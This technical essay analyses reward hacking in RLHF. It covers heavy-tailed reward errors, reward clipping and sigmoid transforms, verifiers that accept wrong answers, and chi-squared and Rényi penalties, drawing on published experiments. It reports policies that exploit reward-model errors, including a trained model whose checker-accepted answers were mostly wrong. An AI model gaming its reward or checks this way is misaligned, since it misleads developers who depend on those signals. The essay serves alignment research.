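In the online discussion of Kwa's argument, a commenter asked what happens when error and true value are both heavy-tailed. Someone who had helped prove the threshold theorems replied that any conclusion requires assumptions about how the two are related and how selection works. They informally expected that errors will usually have heavier tails than true value and will not be independent of it, so the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely large errors are. They saw little reason to expect an outcome overrated by "10 trillion points" to be good, and therefore opposed training AI systems to maximize a fixed, heavy-tailed reward. The commenter concluded that without independence one can predict "effectively nothing" and justify almost any outcome.

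One argument for expecting errors to have the heavier tail is that proxies often fail, and most work only because people notice the failures and correct the measure. A reward model that is as capable as the policy and continually updated with new data might be an exception.

The commenter's conclusion is too strong in one respect. If true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits the gain in true value, however true value and the error are related. The theorems don't determine the gain in general for larger divergences, but a developer can check the high-scoring answers a policy produces at successive stages of training. These answers are common enough to sample, unlike those in the extreme tail of the reference policy.

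## Clipped rewards and stronger penalties

A developer who suspects that a few answers have enormous scoring errors can limit how much a high score counts, or keep the score and replace KL divergence with a penalty that increases more sharply when a rare answer becomes common. Either change can prevent a policy from reaching a huge average score while staying close to the reference policy, but the effect on true value depends on further choices.

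### Clipping as threshold selection

Clipping at a level c replaces the score U with min(U, c). The clipped score has a maximum, so the exponentially tilted policy exists for every penalty strength β. All answers that score c or more receive the same factor, exp(c/β), while an answer that scores d below c receives a factor exp(d/β) times smaller. As β goes to zero, the probability of answers below c goes to zero, and the remaining answers keep their original proportions. The optimum therefore approaches threshold selection at c, and its average true value approaches E[V | U ≥ c].

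The result therefore depends on the clipping level. In the earlier example, 1% of options have a true value of 10, the rest are worthless, and the error has the tail 1/x². With clipping at 11, the policy picks a good option 49% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time in the limit as β goes to 0, where its KL divergence is 4 nats. That limit falls to 3.9% with clipping at 20 and to 1.2% with clipping at 100.

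Kwa and colleagues write that a light-tailed or bounded reward function can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, which is true of the effect they proved for KL penalties. If scores lie between 1 and 11, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average score by at most 1. In the unclipped x⁻³ example, the average rose by 15 for the same divergence. But a bound does not ensure a gain in true value. If the clipping level is very high and the error is independent and heavy-tailed enough, the threshold theorems apply, and the policy's true value ends up close to its starting average.

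Raising c helps exactly when the answers it drops are worse, on average, than the ones it keeps. A developer can check this with answers whose true value is known, but needs enough of them above c, where they are rarest.

Best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, so a strictly increasing transformation of the reward has no effect on which answer is picked. Clipping at c changes the outcome because all answers that reach c tie. If the developer breaks these ties at random, the result approaches threshold selection as n grows. The table gives the share of good options picked in the same example.

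| n | No clipping | Clipping at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 28% | 33% |
| 100 | 32% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 55% |

### Logarithms and sigmoids

Taking the logarithm of the score is gentler than clipping. If P(U > u) = u^(−ν) for u above 1, then

P(ln U > s) = exp(−νs),

which is an exponential tail of scale 1/ν. Tilting by ln U multiplies each answer's probability by U^(1/β), and the average of this factor is finite only if β is larger than 1/ν. The logarithm therefore turns a problem with no optimum at any β into one with an optimum above a critical value.

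It doesn't solve the problem of true value. In the example, ν is 2 and the critical β is 0.5. As β falls, the share of good options rises to about 10% near β = 0.6, then falls back towards 1% as β approaches 0.5. Near that value, the factor U^(1/β) gives most of the weight to scores so large that an extra 10 units of true value hardly matters.

A sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), levels off instead. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a version from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the trained model to produce answers in proportion to their reference probability times the probability of being good. Exponential tilting does this at β = 1 if the score is the logarithm of that second probability. For a reward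 model trained on preference pairs, it is

ln σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference answer's score.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, tilting by raw scores multiplies the second answer's odds relative to the first by 10, while tilting by the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. However large an answer's score, the log-sigmoid can at most double its odds against the reference answer at β = 1. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, which the model can reach and where the reward model should still be reliable.

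Neither function creates exact ties, so a weaker penalty still favours higher scores. Far above the reference, both functions differ from their maximum by about exp(−(r − r_ref)), and the penalty makes this difference negligible once r exceeds r_ref by more than ln(1/β). Both functions therefore act like a soft clip whose level rises slowly as the penalty weakens, from 4.6 units above the reference score at β = 0.01 to 6.9 units above it at β = 0.001.

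Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several reward transformations by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Score used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
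| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of r − r_ref | 70.8% |

The clipping range followed the running mean of the scores, so it probably rose with them instead of setting a firm limit. When Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings in a separate comparison, lower ceilings reduced the damage.

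These results support bounded rewards in PPO, but they are weak evidence about heavy tails. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to stabilizing the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO has no critic, and the sigmoid helped less there. Moderately large scores could produce the same pattern without a heavy tail.

### What clipping removes

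Clipping has a longer history in video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a system that learned seven Atari games with the same settings, although the games' scores differ greatly in scale. Its designers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and acknowledged that the system could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later work used a wider set of games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 points to 89 million, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

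*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that after such clipping, the system maximizes how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. It would choose ten rewards of 1 over a single reward of 100. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so the results were usually good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming the same in healthcare, drone control or network management.

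Clipping does the most harm when true value has a heavy tail, as trading profits can. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another loses 1 on 99 days out of 100 and earns 1,000 on the remaining day. The second earns about 9 a day on average, but if the trader clips daily profits at 10, its average appears to be −0.89. Clipping losses is just as misleading. A strategy that earns 2 on 999 days and loses 10,000 on the thousandth averages about −8 a day, but clipping losses at 10 makes its average appear to be about 2, twice that of the steady strategy.

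The same limit appears in the theory. If the proxy is perfect and true value has the tail 1/x², clipping at c keeps the average true value to at most 2c, however weak the penalty. Without clipping, the average could grow without limit as the penalty weakened. Clipping wastes true value when the highest scores are mostly real, so it is better suited to cases where they are mostly error.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

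Many current training runs give an answer a reward of 1 if a program accepts it and 0 otherwise. This reward can't have a heavy tail, but it is still wrong whenever the program accepts bad work. For example, tests may miss a bug, or a final number may be right by luck.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors doesn't change. If the reference policy produces 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, the optimal policy under a weak penalty is correct about half the time. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the optimal policy is correct at least as often as the reference policy.

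Actual training can do much worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) had a language model with half a billion parameters replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. They first fine-tuned the model on the mixture just described, then trained it with GRPO. The checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

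Let p_H be the probability of an accepted error and p_G that of a correct answer. Moya and colleagues show that under idealized training with exact gradients,

d/dt ln(p_H / p_G) = (s_H − s_G) · g,

where s_H and s_G are the gradients of ln p_H and ln p_G, and g is the gradient of the acceptance rate. Accepted errors gain ground when a change that raises acceptance favours them over correct answers. They also contribute to g in proportion to how common they already are, so a lead can reinforce itself. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. It rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

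No analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the records have the same distribution in both worlds. More data from the same checker doesn't help, and neither does a penalty computed only from the policy and the verdicts. The result assumes that there is no other information about correctness, which a person or another model might provide by reading the answers.

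Moya and colleagues therefore added audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. Each update then also lowers the probability of the errors found, and is adjusted with the intention of keeping the acceptance rate rising as fast as before. The share of test answers that were correct was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter. The task had a single planted flaw, so a quarter of the answers contained plenty of examples of it. Varied or rare errors would probably need far more auditing.

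### Rényi and chi-squared divergences

Kwa and colleagues left open whether a penalty other than KL divergence would guarantee good outcomes under heavy-tailed errors. KL divergence is lenient towards rare answers because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y).

The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

Rényi divergences form a family with an order α above 1:

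D_α(π‖π₀) = ln E₀[w^α] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For a given pair of policies, D_α never falls as α rises.

The policy in the earlier x⁻³ example makes some answers a billion times as likely, but its KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about a million, and its Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats at order 2 and 20 nats at order 10.

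A short calculation explains why such a policy can no longer pass as a small change. The gain in average score is the covariance of w and U under the reference policy, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ σ_U · √χ²(π‖π₀),

where σ_U is the standard deviation of the score under the reference policy. This holds for any score with a finite variance, including many power laws. In the x⁻³ example σ_U is 0.87, so a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. If the variance is infinite, a higher order can still work, because order α needs only a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 at α = 3.

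*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the best policy under a cap on D_α. Unless the cap is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the optimal policy drops every answer below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

| Order | Factor for an answer scoring above t |
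|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Close to exponential in U |
| 2 | Proportional to U − t |
| 3 | Proportional to √(U − t) |
| Very large | Nearly the same for all |

At very high orders, the policy is nearly a quantilizer. Hsu and colleagues use a related family, the Tsallis divergences, to vary the weights between linear and exponential from prompt to prompt. They argue that cautious weights limit the damage when high scores are wrong, but underuse good answers when the scores are accurate.

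### Proxy inflation and true gain

The same paper proves a bound on the proxy gain. Suppose the score, measured from its average, has a tail no heavier than roughly exp(−(x/C)^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Then every policy satisfies

E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + k)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where k depends only on α and θ. A cap on the Rényi divergence thus limits the average score even if θ is below 1, where a cap on the KL divergence would not. The bound covers Weibull-type tails but not power laws, and it is loose for small changes. With θ = ½ and α = 2, the constants in the proof put it at about 335 · C even for a policy identical to the reference policy.

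The theorem rules out runaway inflation of the proxy score but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value. In the example with 1% good options, at order 3, a cap of 4.5 nats gives an optimal policy that picks good options 37% of the time, with an average score of 27. Loosening the cap to 10 nats raises the average score to 400 and cuts the share of good options to 1.2%. The score is finite in both cases, as a finite cap ensures, but almost all of the true gain is lost with the looser cap.

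It also matters whether the developer caps the divergence or subtracts it from the score. Threshold selection makes all the answers it keeps more likely by the same factor, 1/P(U ≥ t), so its Rényi divergence is ln(1/P(U ≥ t)) at every order. Under an x⁻³ tail, the average score is 1.5t and the penalty is only 3β · ln t, so the objective grows without limit as t rises. A Rényi penalty, like a KL penalty, therefore has no optimum when the score is heavy-tailed and unbounded. A chi-squared penalty does have an optimum if the score's variance is finite. In this example, that penalty grows like t³, faster than the average score.

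### Training with a Rényi penalty

The paper's experiments use the penalized form, with β fixed at 1. In the first, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A reward model with half a billion parameters supplied the proxy score, and a larger, more accurate one from the Skywork series served as the gold reward. The researchers evaluated the policy every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

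Ordinary reward-model scores appeared light-tailed, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by rescaling them and raising them to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. At the power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the order of the answers stays the same. The researchers also ran a comparison with unchanged scores.

Under the KL penalty with heavy-tailed scores, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead produced similar curves for Rényi penalties, but that test covered only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and had no KL run for comparison.

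The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. D_α never falls as the order α rises, so keeping β at 1 made the penalty stronger as well as changing its shape. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. Rényi divergences of high order are also hard to estimate because a few answers with very large ratios dominate them, and the evaluations estimated them from only 16 prompts.

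In a second experiment, the high scores came from a reward model's own weaknesses. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts to find unusual token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model overrated. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, again at β = 1, and used a separate OpenAssistant reward model as the gold reward. Under the KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising after the gold reward began to fall. Under both Rényi penalties, the two rose together and then levelled off, and order 4 reduced the upper tail of the Skywork score the most.

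This is better evidence about what happens in practice, because nobody had added the extreme scores by hand. But the gold reward was itself a reward model, and reward models can overrate nonsense, so a stable gold score doesn't establish that the resulting texts were good.

### When correlation is enough

Chi-squared divergence can also guarantee a true gain under some conditions. Applying the covariance argument to the error instead of the score gives, for every policy,

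E_π[V] − E₀[V] ≥ E_π[U] − E₀[U] − σ_X · √χ²(π‖π₀),

where σ_X is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. Any proxy gain larger than the last term must include some true gain. The error may depend on true value and may be heavy-tailed, as long as its variance is finite.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related bound that uses the correlation ρ between proxy and true value under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

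true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

If scores have a minimum, a strong enough chi-squared penalty drops no answers and makes w a linear function of the score. The true gain is then exactly ρ times the proxy gain. Ordinary correlation between true value and score is therefore enough for a true gain, whereas a KL penalty requires true value to correlate with the exponential of the score. As the chi-squared penalty weakens, the policy drops more low-scoring answers and the result depends more on the highest scores, as it did when the cap rose from 4.5 to 10 nats.

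In an RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, each the median of five runs. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. For each penalty, they also reported the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have.

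In a simulation of insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. Policies trained with a penalty on the choice of dose in each situation, as in RLHF, did no better than the reference policy. With either divergence, penalizing changes in the distribution of situations and doses the patient went through closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chatbot answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

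*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method replaces DPO's ln w with w + ln w. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under this penalty makes no answer more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. For R/β = 20, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

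Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

exp(2R) · √( (1 + χ²(π*‖π₀)) / n ),

apart from factors for the range of the implied rewards and the number of policies under consideration, and provided that β suits π*. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose answers the data cover well, including the reference policy itself. This is a guarantee about true reward, but the factor exp(2R) is already 22,000 at R = 5, so it may take a great many pairs to become useful.

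The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward through the standard preference formula. Under this assumption, errors come only from having too few comparisons, so they shrink as the data grow. If the people comparing answers consistently prefer flattery to accuracy, more comparisons will only teach the policy that preference more precisely.
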